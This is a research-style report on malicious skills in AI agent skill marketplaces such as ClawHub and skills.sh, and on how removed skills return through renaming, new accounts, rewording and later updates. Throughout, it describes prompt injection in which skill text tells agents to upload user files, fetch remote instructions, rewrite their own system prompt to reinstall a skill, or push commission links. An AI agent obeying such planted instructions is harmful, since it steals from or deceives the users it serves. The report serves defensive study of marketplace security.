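# Can marketplaces for agent skills be kept clean when removed malicious skills keep coming back?

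## What an agent skill is and how a removed one comes back

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products have since adopted it. Skill marketplaces are sites where people and agents can search for skills and install them. Since early 2026, attackers have uploaded large numbers of malicious skills to these marketplaces, and when an operator removes one, the attacker often uploads it again under another name or account.

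### Agents and skill folders

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to tools that let it act on a computer. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) described OpenClaw, a popular agent, as running on the user's own machine and carrying out shell commands, file operations and network requests. Shell commands are typed instructions to the operating system, so an agent that can run them can do most of what its user could do at the keyboard.

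Every skill is a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md. The file has a short header with the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. In *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), Anthropic, which designed the format, compares writing a skill to preparing a guide for a new employee.

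The Agent Skills standard describes loading in three stages. At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a task matches a description, it reads the whole SKILL.md into its context, the text the model is working from. Then it follows the instructions, running scripts and opening other files as needed. This saves space in the context, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks. The model receives the description of every installed skill in every session, even if no one uses the skill. And when the agent runs a script, only the output enters the context, so the model can act on a result without having read the code that produced it.

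### What installing a skill hands over

Installing a skill means copying its folder to a place where the agent looks. The agent runs under the user's account, and the operating system grants access based on that account, not on who wrote the program. A script that the agent starts therefore gets the user's access to files, network and saved passwords. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that a skill gains no privileges that the agent's session lacked, but it gains the authority to direct an agent that already has them. Some agents run skills inside a sandbox, a walled-off environment that limits the damage, but the standard does not require one.

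The standard also has no working equivalent of the permission requests on a phone. An author may list tools in the header, but the list approves those tools in advance and doesn't block others. Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 listings on two marketplaces in July and August 2026 and found evidence that half could run shell commands and 13% could reach credentials such as passwords and access keys. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what the folder could do.

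So the user approves a description but in practice lets the skill do everything the agent can do. Li and colleagues explain that this approval attaches to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its text, so it still applies if the author later rewrites the instructions.

A skill can do harm through its scripts or its prose. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill called math-calculator whose script also opened a connection that gave an attacker control of the machine, as conventional malware does. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with no code, a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the user's file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. This is prompt injection, which is text placed where a language model will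 read it to make the model act against its user's interests.

Attackers often combine malicious code with prompt injection. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports on 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand. All of them contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection, which prepares the agent to accept code that a person would probably refuse. A common payload is an infostealer, a program that needs to run only once to collect saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets and send them to the attacker.

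### The life of a listing

ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, shows how publishing usually works. A publisher signs in with an account on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. During the first big campaign, according to Li and colleagues, any account more than a week old could publish. The publisher then uploads the skill's folder with one command, giving it a name and a version number. Each later upload creates a new version record that nobody can alter.

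Automatic scanners then check the submission using fixed rules or a language model and give it a verdict. The labels in OpenClaw's *Security Audits* include Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious. Scanners mainly check whether a skill's contents fit its stated purpose, since many legitimate skills need passwords or shell commands. OpenClaw warns users that a Pass doesn't guarantee a skill is safe.

The skill then appears as a listing, with its files, scan results, download count and stars. Its full name begins with the owner's namespace, such as @openclaw in @openclaw/demo, which suggests who published it. When someone installs the skill, OpenClaw records where it came from so that a later update can fetch the newest version from the same place (OpenClaw, *How ClawHub Works*). According to *skills registry threat models* (2026), an essay comparing skill marketplaces with older software registries,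 the programs that install skills commonly update them without asking the user again, even if the new version needs access to a secret that the old one did not.

Any signed-in user can report the listing. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, staff can hide or quarantine it, which blocks installation while they decide, or remove it and ban the publisher's account. Removal by the marketplace is called a takedown.

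Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't delete the folder already on a user's disk, and the agent keeps reading that folder without checking the marketplace. Li and colleagues found no mechanism in the skill format for revoking installed copies. They recount a July 2026 campaign, described by the security firm Zenity Labs, in which the hosting platforms removed the malicious entries within twelve hours of the report, but copies survived in other code repositories, on sites that had mirrored the listings and on users' machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* told readers that they still had to remove the skills by hand.

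Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, automatically uninstalls any extension on its block list of malicious extensions, according to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*. This works only if the client, the program on the user's machine, checks the list. Even deleting a malicious skill can come too late, because the skill may already have written text into the instruction files that an agent reads at every startup, and that text remains after the skill's folder is deleted. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a skill that told the agent to rewrite its own system prompt, the instructions it always works under, so that it would reinstall the skill after deletion.

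Some marketplaces list skills without hosting the files. *Context Matters* (2026) documents that ClawHub distributes skills itself, while skills.sh, another large marketplace, has the user's computer fetch them from GitHub. A skill delisted from skills.sh therefore stays on GitHub unless GitHub removes it too.

### Four ways back

Malicious resubmission means putting a removed malicious item, or a variant of it, back on the same marketplace. Suppose an account called marta-dev publishes a skill called `pdf-helper` that steals browser passwords, and the marketplace removes it.

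The easiest way to bring back a removed skill is to upload the same content under a new name. Staff removed the listing but left the account alone, so marta-dev uploads the identical folder as `pdf-toolkit`. Attackers often choose a new name that people confuse with a trusted skill's, such as `pdf-procesing` for the popular `pdf-processing`, a practice called typosquatting.

If staff ban marta-dev as well, the attacker can upload an identical folder from a new account, k-olsen-tools. Replacing banned accounts with new, bought or stolen ones is called account churn. A stolen account is more useful to the attacker than a new one because it comes with its owner's good record.

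If the marketplace now blocks every file it has removed, the attacker can reword the instructions, rearrange the script and publish the result as `document-wizard`, which matches nothing on the block list and steals the same passwords. An easy way to get altered content is repackaging, in which the attacker copies a legitimate skill, perhaps a popular invoicing one, adds the password theft and publishes it as their own.

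An attacker can also come back with a skill that is harmless at first. For example, a new account might publish a weather skill that does only what its description says. The skill passes review and two thousand people install it. Two months later, an ordinary update delivers version 1.4, which steals passwords. The listing doesn't even have to change, because a skill can tell the agent to fetch further instructions from a web page the publisher controls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills depended on unverifiable outside content of this kind, compared with 21% of confirmed malicious skills. Many skills presumably do this only because it is convenient for their authors, which makes the practice hard to ban.

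The evidence so far suggests that much of the malicious supply is repetition, although nobody has cleanly separated skills that return after removal from those that were mass-uploaded in the first place. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw attackers republish the same skill under new names and new authors, and traced more than forty skills with one pattern to a single party. Liu and colleagues attributed 54.1% of their confirmed cases to one actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands. A set of skills from one actor, usually built on one template, is called a campaign. When Yang and colleagues removed exact copies from a collection of 703 malicious skills found on public marketplaces, 193 were left.

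### What "clean" could mean

The obvious measure is the fraction of listings that are malicious. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about one in 630. Yang and colleagues re-examined those 157 under a stricter definition that required evidence of intent to compromise the user, and kept 95, or roughly one in 1,000. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found 76 among the 3,984 skills they analysed, nearly one in 50, and had not had time to check everything their scanners flagged. Pandey and colleagues report threat verdicts on one listing in 20, but those verdicts come from an automatic score, and human review is unfinished. These studies looked at different marketplaces in different months and disagree about what to count, so a malicious share is nearly meaningless without its definition.

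The malicious share of listings is also a weak measure because it can fall as harmless listings are added, even if the operator does nothing about malware. One marketplace, SkillsMP, grew from about 15,000 skills in December 2025 to 73,000 a month later, and by November 2026 it indexed over four million skill files.

The number of malicious items live at one time avoids that problem and measures what a user could run into then. Of the 76 skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed as malicious, eight were still available on ClawHub when the team published its findings.

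Installs of malicious items are the closest measure of harm, because a hundred listings that nobody opens do less damage than one with ten thousand users. They are also the hardest to count accurately. Li and colleagues report more than 1.7 million installations for the July 2026 campaign, but that is not the number of victims, because attackers can inflate download counts and one person or automated system may install the same skill many times.

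The number live follows from a simple relation. In a steady state, where as many malicious items leave each day as arrive,

number live = arrivals per day × mean days live.

An item's exposure time is the time from its publication until nobody can install it, and the formula uses the mean exposure time. If 20 malicious skills arrive each day and each stays up for three days, the marketplace holds the 20 from each of the last three days, or 60 in all. If staff remove each one after three hours, an eighth of a day, the average number live is 20 × 0.125 = 2.5.

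The number of malicious skills live at once depends on their mean exposure time, so a few long-lived ones can keep it high even when staff remove most of them quickly. Suppose 20 malicious skills appear each day, and staff remove 19 within three hours but take 60 days to find the last one. The mean exposure time is then about 3.1 days and about 62 are live at once, slightly more than if all 20 had stayed up for three days. An operator may therefore truthfully report that 95% of malicious skills disappear within hours while dozens remain live. If staff never find the last one, the number live never levels off and grows by one a day.

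Every resubmission counts as an arrival in the formula. If an attacker keeps 60 skills live by replacing each one as soon as it is removed, cutting exposure time from three days to three hours raises arrivals from 20 a day to 480 and leaves the number live at 60. Real attackers are less persistent than that. Faster removal still helps users, because a skill removed after three hours has had little time to collect installs, but it reduces the number live only to the extent that the attacker must spend money, effort or time to come back.

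Four kinds of rules affect these quantities. Takedown rules govern how quickly a malicious listing disappears, what disappears with it, and whether the removal reaches installed copies. These rules can remove too much. *skills registry threat models* notes that several marketplaces treat removing a skill and banning its publisher as one operation, so a scanner's mistake can hide everything an honest author has published. Identity rules determine who may open an account and what it takes to open another after a ban, so they are the natural check on account churn. Reputation rules determine what a publisher gains from age, downloads, ratings, or a verified badge, which affects which listings people and agents are likely to install. Review rules set the checks a skill must pass before it appears and each time it changes. The reviewer has to judge a prose document whose effect depends on how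 a language model will read it.

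## ClawHub: the first large skill marketplace under attack

ClawHub opened with almost no control over who could publish, and attackers arrived within weeks. Between February and September 2026, the OpenClaw project, which runs ClawHub, added scanners, daily rescans, automatic bans and stricter naming rules, often just after an outside security firm had found a problem. The record is incomplete, but it shows fairly well how each rule affected attackers who came back.

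### The first wave

According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, an account called aslaep123 uploaded the first malicious skill on 27 January 2026. The skill was disguised as a trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Three more malicious skills followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account, hightower6eu.

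The security company Koi disclosed the attack the next day. Koi (2026) had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. An OpenClaw agent did much of the auditing, and Oren Yomtov, the researcher who ran it, checked every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

Each ClawHavoc skill had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section, which told the user to install a helper program that was actually malware before the skill would work. On Windows it was a trojan that could record keystrokes, and on a Mac it was Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Antiy found that the documentation often ran to 500 or 700 lines and suspected that a language model had written it. Antiy argues that the many engineers among OpenClaw's users were easier to fool because they are used to installing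 extra components to get an AI tool running.

The malware itself was hosted on other websites. VirusTotal examined one of hightower6eu's skills, supposedly for looking up Yahoo Finance data. No antivirus engine flagged it, because the folder held almost no code. Only a language model that read the skill's text detected the instruction to download and run a program from an untrusted source.

Koi's list of names shows how little effort the campaign put into filling its catalogue. More than two dozen entries are named `youtube-summarize` plus a different random ending, and names for cryptocurrency wallets, stock prices and automatic updaters repeat in the same way. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 names that imitated ClawHub's own command-line program. The six skills outside the campaign were made with more individual care. Two were working Polymarket search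 tools with a backdoor hidden deep in the code, and one was a weather tool that sent the agent's file of access keys to an outside address.

An attacker needed a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account to publish these skills. Snyk (2026), the security company where Beurer-Kellner's team works, notes that ClawHub required neither a code signature nor a security review. The age rule put no limit on what an account could do after its first week, so one account could upload 354 malicious skills in a day. If ClawHub had allowed each account ten new skills a day, uploading that many in a day would have taken 36 week-old accounts.

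Snyk also found that daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February. The attack accounted for some of that growth. Attackers made 386 malicious uploads on 31 January alone, which may well have been most of that day's submissions.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub from early 2026 range from 49 to 1,184. Most are probably accurate for what was counted.

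Koi examined the catalogue as of about 1 February. A day later, VirusTotal had analysed more than 3,016 skills and tied 314 of them, all malicious, to the publisher hightower6eu. Koi's 335 skills, grouped by campaign, are largely the same as VirusTotal's 314, grouped by publisher. Both firms published identical digital fingerprints for the Windows and Mac programs that the skills led to, so adding the two figures would count many skills twice. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 across ClawHub and GitHub from 27 January to 1 February.

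Antiy's much larger number includes skills that ClawHub had already taken down. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages in the marketplace's historical repository as of 5 February and traced them to 12 accounts. Two accounts, hightower6eu with 677 and sakaen736jih with 390, supplied 90% of them.

Antiy's timeline is hard to reconcile with its total. The timeline accounts for about 390 malicious skills up to 31 January, so nearly 800 of the packages in the total would have arrived in the next five days, while Koi's list was public and ClawHub's staff were deleting skills. If so, most of the packages appeared after the attack was discovered. But Antiy gives no dates for those packages, and some may be new versions of skills already counted.

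Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also worked from an archive, which held every skill ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February, but they counted only the 76 that people had confirmed as malicious. That count is a minimum, because their scanner raised at least one critical alarm on 534 skills and the team had not reviewed them all.

*ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, checked 2,556 skills against a standard list of security risks for language-model software and called 49 of them (about 2%) likely malicious. At the other extreme, the antivirus company Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks carried malicious payloads, according to Unit 42, the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks.

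| Source and date | What it counted | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | All 2,857 skills then listed | 341 | 11.9% |
| VirusTotal, 2 February | Skills from one publisher | 314 | not applicable |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 5 February | 3,984 skills ever hosted, confirmed by hand | 76 | 1.9% |
| Antiy, 5 February | Packages in the historical repository | 1,184 | not given |
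| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 skills | 824 | under 8% |

Koi's two audits are the only pair in the table that used the same method. Over two weeks, the number of malicious skills Koi had found more than doubled, but their share fell by about a third because harmless skills were being added faster. In the second audit, Koi also found about 25 new categories of malicious skill, including fake security scanners.

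Counts differ even for a single account. Antiy attributes 19 packages to an account called zaycv, while Snyk attributes to it more than 40 skills that follow the same pattern.

The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. Koi put aslaep123's skills in a separate campaign from ClawHavoc because they used a different lure, a fake login tool. But the Mac versions of aslaep123's, ClawHavoc's and zaycv's skills all fetched their malware from the same server. Antiy listed the links between the accounts as an open question. A marketplace that treats each account as a separate person would miss this kind of connection, which anyone could have found by comparing where the skills sent their users.

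### Skills that came back

In the clearest case of a removed skill returning to ClawHub, the skill was back in less than a day. On 2 February Luca Beurer-Kellner of Snyk identified a malicious skill called `clawhub`, which posed as the marketplace's official command-line tool. Its publisher was zaycv, and its download counter stood at 7,743. ClawHub removed the skill on 3 February, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*. Later that day another Snyk researcher found it listed again as `clawdhub1`. When Snyk published its warning on 4 February, the new listing was still live and had nearly 100 installations.

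Snyk names zaycv as the only ClawHub account involved, so staff appear to have deleted the listing but left the publisher free to upload another. Uploading under a new name from the same account is the easiest way to return. The takedown did set the attacker back, because `clawdhub1` had to start again from zero downloads, but how much depends on whether the removed listing's 7,743 downloads were real.

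Of the eight confirmed malicious skills still live when Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published on 5 February, two belonged to zaycv, whose impostor tool ClawHub had removed two days earlier. Three belonged to aslaep123. Koi had named all three on 1 February and sent its whole list to ClawHub for removal. One of them, `base-agent`, had gone up on 28 January, so its exposure time was at least eight days, about half of them after Koi had reported it. A better scanner would not have helped here, because Koi had already found these skills and someone still had to work through its list.

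Antiy found a larger leftover on the same day. Sixty packages from one account, moonshine-100rze, were still reachable, with 14,285 downloads between them.

ClawHub had scanners by the spring, but malicious skills still came back. Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and described five malicious skills that nothing had blocked. One account published two of them on 17 May as assistants for TradingView, a charting site. Both used the ClawHavoc template almost unchanged, with the same kind of prerequisite section, which sent the user or agent to an outside page for a command to run. The attacker had changed the server and the infostealer. Koi had documented more than 300 skills with this structure in February, yet ClawHub's audit gave one of the two a Pass and the other no verdict.

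A third skill, `omnicogg`, still delivered Atomic Stealer from the server address that the February reports had published. The attacker had inflated one of its files beyond the size that many scanners will process, and VirusTotal returned a clean verdict. The software-security company JFrog had publicly described the skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May, at least six weeks later.

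The remaining two skills contained nothing that an antivirus product would look for. `money-radar` offered financial advice to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Every time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and told the agent to recommend them using links that paid the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations without touching the listing. The other skill, `letssendit`, had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price.

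It is debatable whether steering users to commission links belongs in the same category as stealing passwords. Both of these skills did what their text described, and the harm was that the agent was serving someone other than the user. A rule against returning malware would not clearly apply if the publisher brought `money-radar` back with different products.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its findings don't show how common malicious skills were. They do show that a known template could pass the new checks and that a publicly exposed skill could stay up for weeks.

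### What OpenClaw added

The first new defence was a report button. According to Antiy, OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, introduced its rules in early February. Each logged-in user could have up to 20 reports open at once, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three different users had reported. This was quick to build and worked when no staff were available, but three accounts were enough to hide an honest competitor's skill. OpenClaw's current rules no longer mention the threshold, and they allow action against the accounts of users who abuse reports.

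ClawHub began scanning skills the same month through a partnership with VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub bundles each new skill into an archive with a record of its publisher and version history, then computes the archive's fingerprint. If VirusTotal already has a verdict for that fingerprint, ClawHub uses it. Otherwise VirusTotal analyses the bundle, and a language model summarises what the skill would do. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, leaves suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocks downloads of malicious ones.

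Because the fingerprinted bundle includes the publisher's details, a removed skill uploaded unchanged from a new account gets a new fingerprint, and the lookup finds no match. The copy then gets a fresh analysis, which should reach the same verdict as the first, but the system catches the copy only if it does. Comparing only the skill's own files would identify an exact copy immediately, although it would still miss a reworded one.

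ClawHub also began rescanning every active skill daily to catch those that become malicious after approval. TechRadar reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned existing skills and added credential theft later. Rescans can also catch older malicious skills that the scanner previously missed. They can do little about `money-radar`, whose text stayed the same while the product list on the publisher's website changed.

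OpenClaw warned in its announcement that a skill using ordinary language to direct an agent towards harm would not match any virus signature, and it called the scan one layer among several.

The next layer was ClawScan, OpenClaw's own audit system, which also relies on a language model. ClawHub's *Ai Security Audit* (2026), a verdict page from March, shows its review of a skill that provided a checklist for auditing the security of AI services. ClawScan rated the skill suspicious, with medium confidence, because its instructions kept referring to an outside threat database without explaining how the skill would reach it. This was reasonable to flag, but careless, honest authors often leave the same kind of gap.

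In June OpenClaw added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions and other risks particular to agents. *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that every listing also has a Skill Card, which describes what the skill does, who published it and where it came from. ClawHub verifies the card instead of relying on the publisher's word.

By September, OpenClaw listed four parts of the audit: SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner, VirusTotal, and ClawScan, which weighs the findings of the other three. In February, VirusTotal's verdict alone approved or blocked a skill. OpenClaw now treats that verdict as supporting evidence, most useful for detecting known malware. A.I.G cannot block an installation by itself either.

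A.I.G could not inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejected any skill that contained them until Tencent shipped a fix. Refusing a file type outright is a blunt rule, but it is easy to enforce, and attackers can't get around it by rewording a skill.

ClawHub lets authors find out why a scanner blocked their work. OpenClaw tells publishers of blocked versions to download the stored scan results, fix the listing and upload again under a higher version number. Attackers get the same report, but if ClawHub withheld the details, authors hit by false alarms would have to guess what to fix, and a language-model reviewer produces a fair number of false alarms. Blockchain.News' *NVIDIA SkillSpector exposes scan gaps* (2026) reported in June that, by OpenClaw's own figures, agreement between the scanning tools was below 8.5%.

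### What a ban does

OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* policy prohibits creating or rotating accounts to evade bans, and repeatedly uploading hidden, removed or blocked content to ClawHub without fixing the problem. It also prohibits flooding a category with near-identical skills, as ClawHavoc did.

Enforcement against known malware is automatic. OpenClaw wrote in June that it had used VirusTotal's results to flag such skills and ban their publishers. Staff can also place a moderation hold on a publisher or a listing, which can hide existing skills and keep the publisher's future uploads hidden until someone reviews them. Hiding future uploads does more to keep removed skills from coming back than taking down any one skill, because it would have stopped `clawdhub1` from going live. Staff can lift the hold if the alarm proves false.

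Since then OpenClaw has added a daily check on publishers. ClawHub computes what it calls abuse pressure signals for each account, and an account that crosses the threshold for a potential ban can receive an automatic warning with a deadline. If the next eligible scan after the deadline still puts the account over the threshold, ClawHub may act against it without waiting for staff, but weaker signals never trigger automatic action.

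This procedure is slow compared with ClawHavoc. An account that behaved like hightower6eu would upload hundreds of skills on its first day, then go through at least two scans and a warning period before a ban. OpenClaw can skip the warning in obvious cases, and malware has a quicker route to a ban, so the signal is probably meant mainly for spam publishers and cases that no scanner has settled. It should suit accounts that publish in bulk, but an account with only two skills, like the one behind the TradingView assistants, provides very little evidence of a publishing pattern.

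A banned account loses its API tokens, the credentials that let a program publish on the owner's behalf. ClawHub may also hide or remove its listings, and the owner can appeal through a form. These penalties apply to the account, and OpenClaw's moderation and usage rules describe no method for recognising that a new account belongs to somebody already banned. The rule against rotating accounts therefore lets staff punish evasion only after they have noticed it some other way. If the entry rule from February still holds, a banned publisher can return after a week with a new GitHub account, or immediately with a spare one that is old enough.

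The evidence doesn't show how often banned publishers did this. The return that Snyk reported used an old account. The five skills that Unit 42 found may have come from newcomers copying ClawHavoc's text, which had been public for months. The server behind `omnicogg` suggests that the original attackers were involved, or at least someone using their equipment. Unit 42 found that new skills were still sending traffic to that server more than three months after it was exposed. Banning ClawHub accounts didn't affect the server, because it was never on ClawHub.

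OpenClaw's rules also contain no step that deletes or disables an installed copy. Deletion would not have been enough for some of the early skills anyway. Unit 42 describes fake automatic updaters that scheduled a recurring task on the victim's computer, which kept the connection to the attacker open after the user removed the skill.

Koi offered a partial remedy in February with Clawdex, a free skill that compares a user's installed skills with Koi's list of malicious ones. It only helps people who know to check. Using it also means installing another skill from a marketplace where Koi soon found fake security scanners.

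### Official-looking names and rankings

A returning attacker has no track record, so it helps to use someone else's. In February, zaycv took the name `clawhub` on ClawHub, which suggests that nobody had reserved it for the marketplace. Four months later, the same weakness appeared in namespaces.

Manifold Security disclosed on 17 June that 23 third-party plugins on ClawHub had names beginning with @OpenClaw/ or @ClawHub/, though their publishers had no connection with either. Plugins are add-on packages that ClawHub lists alongside skills. Manifold had looked at 1,508 listings, so about one in 65 falsely claimed to be official. These details come from *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a brief that the Chinese outlet DoNews labels as machine-written. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) covers the same practice, which security researchers call scope squatting.

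Manifold found no malicious code in the 23 plugins. But a later update can add it, and an official-looking name helps a plugin gain installs in the meantime.

ClawHub tightened its naming rules on the day of the disclosure and had unlisted all 23 plugins by 19 June. It also opened a process for ownership disputes, in which an organisation submits evidence and staff can reserve, transfer, rename or quarantine a namespace.

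Of the rules ClawHub adopted in 2026, this one seems the hardest for a banned publisher to evade by coming back, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attacker or judging any text. If only OpenClaw can publish under @openclaw, opening more accounts doesn't help a banned publisher use that name. The rule protects a name only if someone claims it. OpenClaw can reserve its own, but a small company with a popular tool may learn that ClawHub has a claims process only after a stranger has used its name.

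Attackers can fake popularity more easily than a reserved name. In March 2026 the security company Silverfort reported a flaw in ClawHub's ranking, which affects which skills people and agents see first. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had already advised users not to treat popularity as a sign of safety, because they had seen malicious skills reach high download counts before removal. OpenClaw now prohibits inflating downloads, installs or stars through automation, fake accounts or paid engagement, but it is unclear whether it can detect this. Its *Security Audits* page still lists downloads and stars among the trust signals to check before installing.

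An attacker who can game the ranking avoids most of the penalty for having listings removed. Losing 7,743 downloads hurt zaycv only to the extent that the next skill had to build them up again.

### Figures since June

OpenClaw's latest count for the whole marketplace dates from 1 June 2026. According to Blockchain.News, OpenClaw and NVIDIA released scan results for 67,453 skills, with 0.31% rated malicious, or about 210. The share was nearly forty times as high in Koi's audit of 1 February.

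ClawHub was clearly cleaner by June, but the comparison overstates the improvement. Koi counted 341 malicious skills that anyone could install on the day of its audit. OpenClaw counted 210 that its scanners recognised, which ClawHub is supposed to block from download. The 0.31% therefore leaves out the malicious skills that users could still run into, which were the ones the scanners had missed, as they had missed Unit 42's five a few weeks earlier.

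In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* that researchers at the security company Acronis had identified more than 575 such skills. They posed as utilities and delivered trojans, infostealers and cryptocurrency miners. Pogorelec names no marketplace and gives no dates for the skills, so the 575 may include many of February's. Neither this figure nor OpenClaw's includes how long each skill stayed available, so nobody can work out how many malicious skills a ClawHub user could have installed on a given day.

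## Skill indexes that list copies kept on GitHub

Unlike ClawHub, the sites skills.sh, SkillsMP and skills.rest are indexes. They link to skills in GitHub repositories, the project folders where developers keep their work, but don't control those repositories. Anyone with a repository's address can install a skill from it, whether or not an index lists the skill.

### How a skill gets into an index, and out

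The web-hosting company Vercel runs skills.sh and calls it "a leaderboard, not a registry" in *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*. Authors put skills in their own GitHub repositories instead of submitting them to skills.sh, and other people install them with a command-line program. If the user has agreed to share usage data, the program reports the installation to Vercel. The first report creates the skill's listing, and skills.sh ranks skills by number of installations. Publishers don't need a Vercel account, so Vercel has no account to ban. The closest equivalent is to exclude a GitHub source from the leaderboard.

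SkillsMP and skills.rest find skills by crawling GitHub. According to SkillsMP's FAQ, its crawler regularly picks up new and changed skills and skips repositories with fewer than two stars. A star is GitHub's version of a like, so two spare accounts are enough to pass this filter.

When Vercel receives an installation report, its system compares the skill folder's digital fingerprint with that of the last version it reviewed. If the folder has changed, Claude reads the text files and rates the skill safe or suspicious, based on whether a user could read it and understand what it will do. Vercel later added audits by the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk, and the installer now shows their results before it adds a skill (*Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*). Because an installation triggers Claude's review, at least one user receives new or changed content before Claude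 has read it.

A flagged skill disappears from the ranking and from search, but its page stays up behind a warning. Vercel excludes a skill from the directory entirely only if it fails every partner's audit. Removing the files from GitHub takes several more steps by different people.

| Step | Who can take it | What is still there afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the listing | The index | The listing's own page, the repository and everything below |
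| Delist the skill | The index | The repository, its forks, entries in other indexes |
| Delete the repository | GitHub or the owner | Forks, and indexes' stored copies and old entries |
| Delete every fork | GitHub, or each fork's owner | Stored copies and installed copies |

A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, and any GitHub user can make one with a click. Suppose marta-dev keeps the password-stealing `pdf-helper` on GitHub and thirty people fork it. If GitHub deletes marta-dev's repository, the thirty forks remain, each under a different owner's name. As soon as someone installs from one of them and the program reports it, skills.sh lists the same malware again, without marta-dev doing anything. SkillsMP's filter helps a little, because a new fork starts with no stars.

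Other indexes make more copies. According to its *Privacy & Takedown* page, OpenSkillIndex, a smaller index, stores the raw text of every skill it finds on GitHub. Authors must email to have their content removed, and removal affects only that index. Entries can also remain after the files they point to are gone. In *Why is a deleted skill still listed on skills.sh*, a user of Vercel's support forum complained that skills.sh still listed a skill called `docuseal` after its makers had renamed it, while the renamed version didn't appear in search.

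### What happened to 157 reported skills

The main study of these indexes is *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 the team collected 73,193 skills from SkillsMP and 25,187 from skills.rest. These 98,380 skills came from 13,590 repositories.

The team narrowed these down in three stages. Static checks, which look for suspicious patterns without running anything, flagged 4,287 skills, using fixed rules for scripts and a language model for the prose instructions. The team then ran each flagged skill several times, for up to 60 seconds a time, in an isolated container planted with fake passwords and access keys. In 762 cases the monitoring recorded something suspicious, such as a fake key leaving the container. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.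 Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools that do risky-looking things, such as programs for testing a network's defences.

The team calls its count of 157 malicious skills a minimum, but its estimate of how many it missed is hard to interpret. Two researchers examined 413 of the 4,130 skills that the static checks had flagged but the team had not confirmed as malicious. They classed 93.2% as containing dormant triggers that a minute in the container would not set off, 4.9% as legitimate security tools and 1.9% as missed attacks. If the dormant group were all malicious, the true total would be around 4,000. That seems unlikely, because the static checks flagged things as common as reading an access key from the computer's settings, yet the three groups leave no room for ordinary harmless skills. The team extrapolates only from the 1.9%, which gives about 78 more malicious skills.

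In a larger count, the antivirus company ESET reported more than 3,000 malicious skills among about 900,000, or roughly one in 300. That is about twice the share that Liu's team confirmed.

The publisher with the brand template was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills. Each imitated a different brand, across 15 industries, and all of them shared 26 identical lines. The publisher adapted the parts a user would see to each brand but left the hidden instructions mostly unchanged. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing skills with one another would have exposed the whole set with very little effort. An index is well placed to make this comparison because it has already collected the text of every skill it lists.

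The team reported all 157. The sites had removed 147 (93.6%) by the time the team submitted its paper, and they later removed the other ten, so the revised version gives a removal rate of 100%.

This figure shows that operators act when researchers give them a list with evidence. It shows very little about how clean the indexes are, because it covers only skills that somebody had already found. The malicious skills had gone undetected for three months, and removing them promptly once they were reported does not help people who had already installed one. The 100% also combines skills that were "removed or deindexed", and a deindexed skill and its forks may still be on GitHub.

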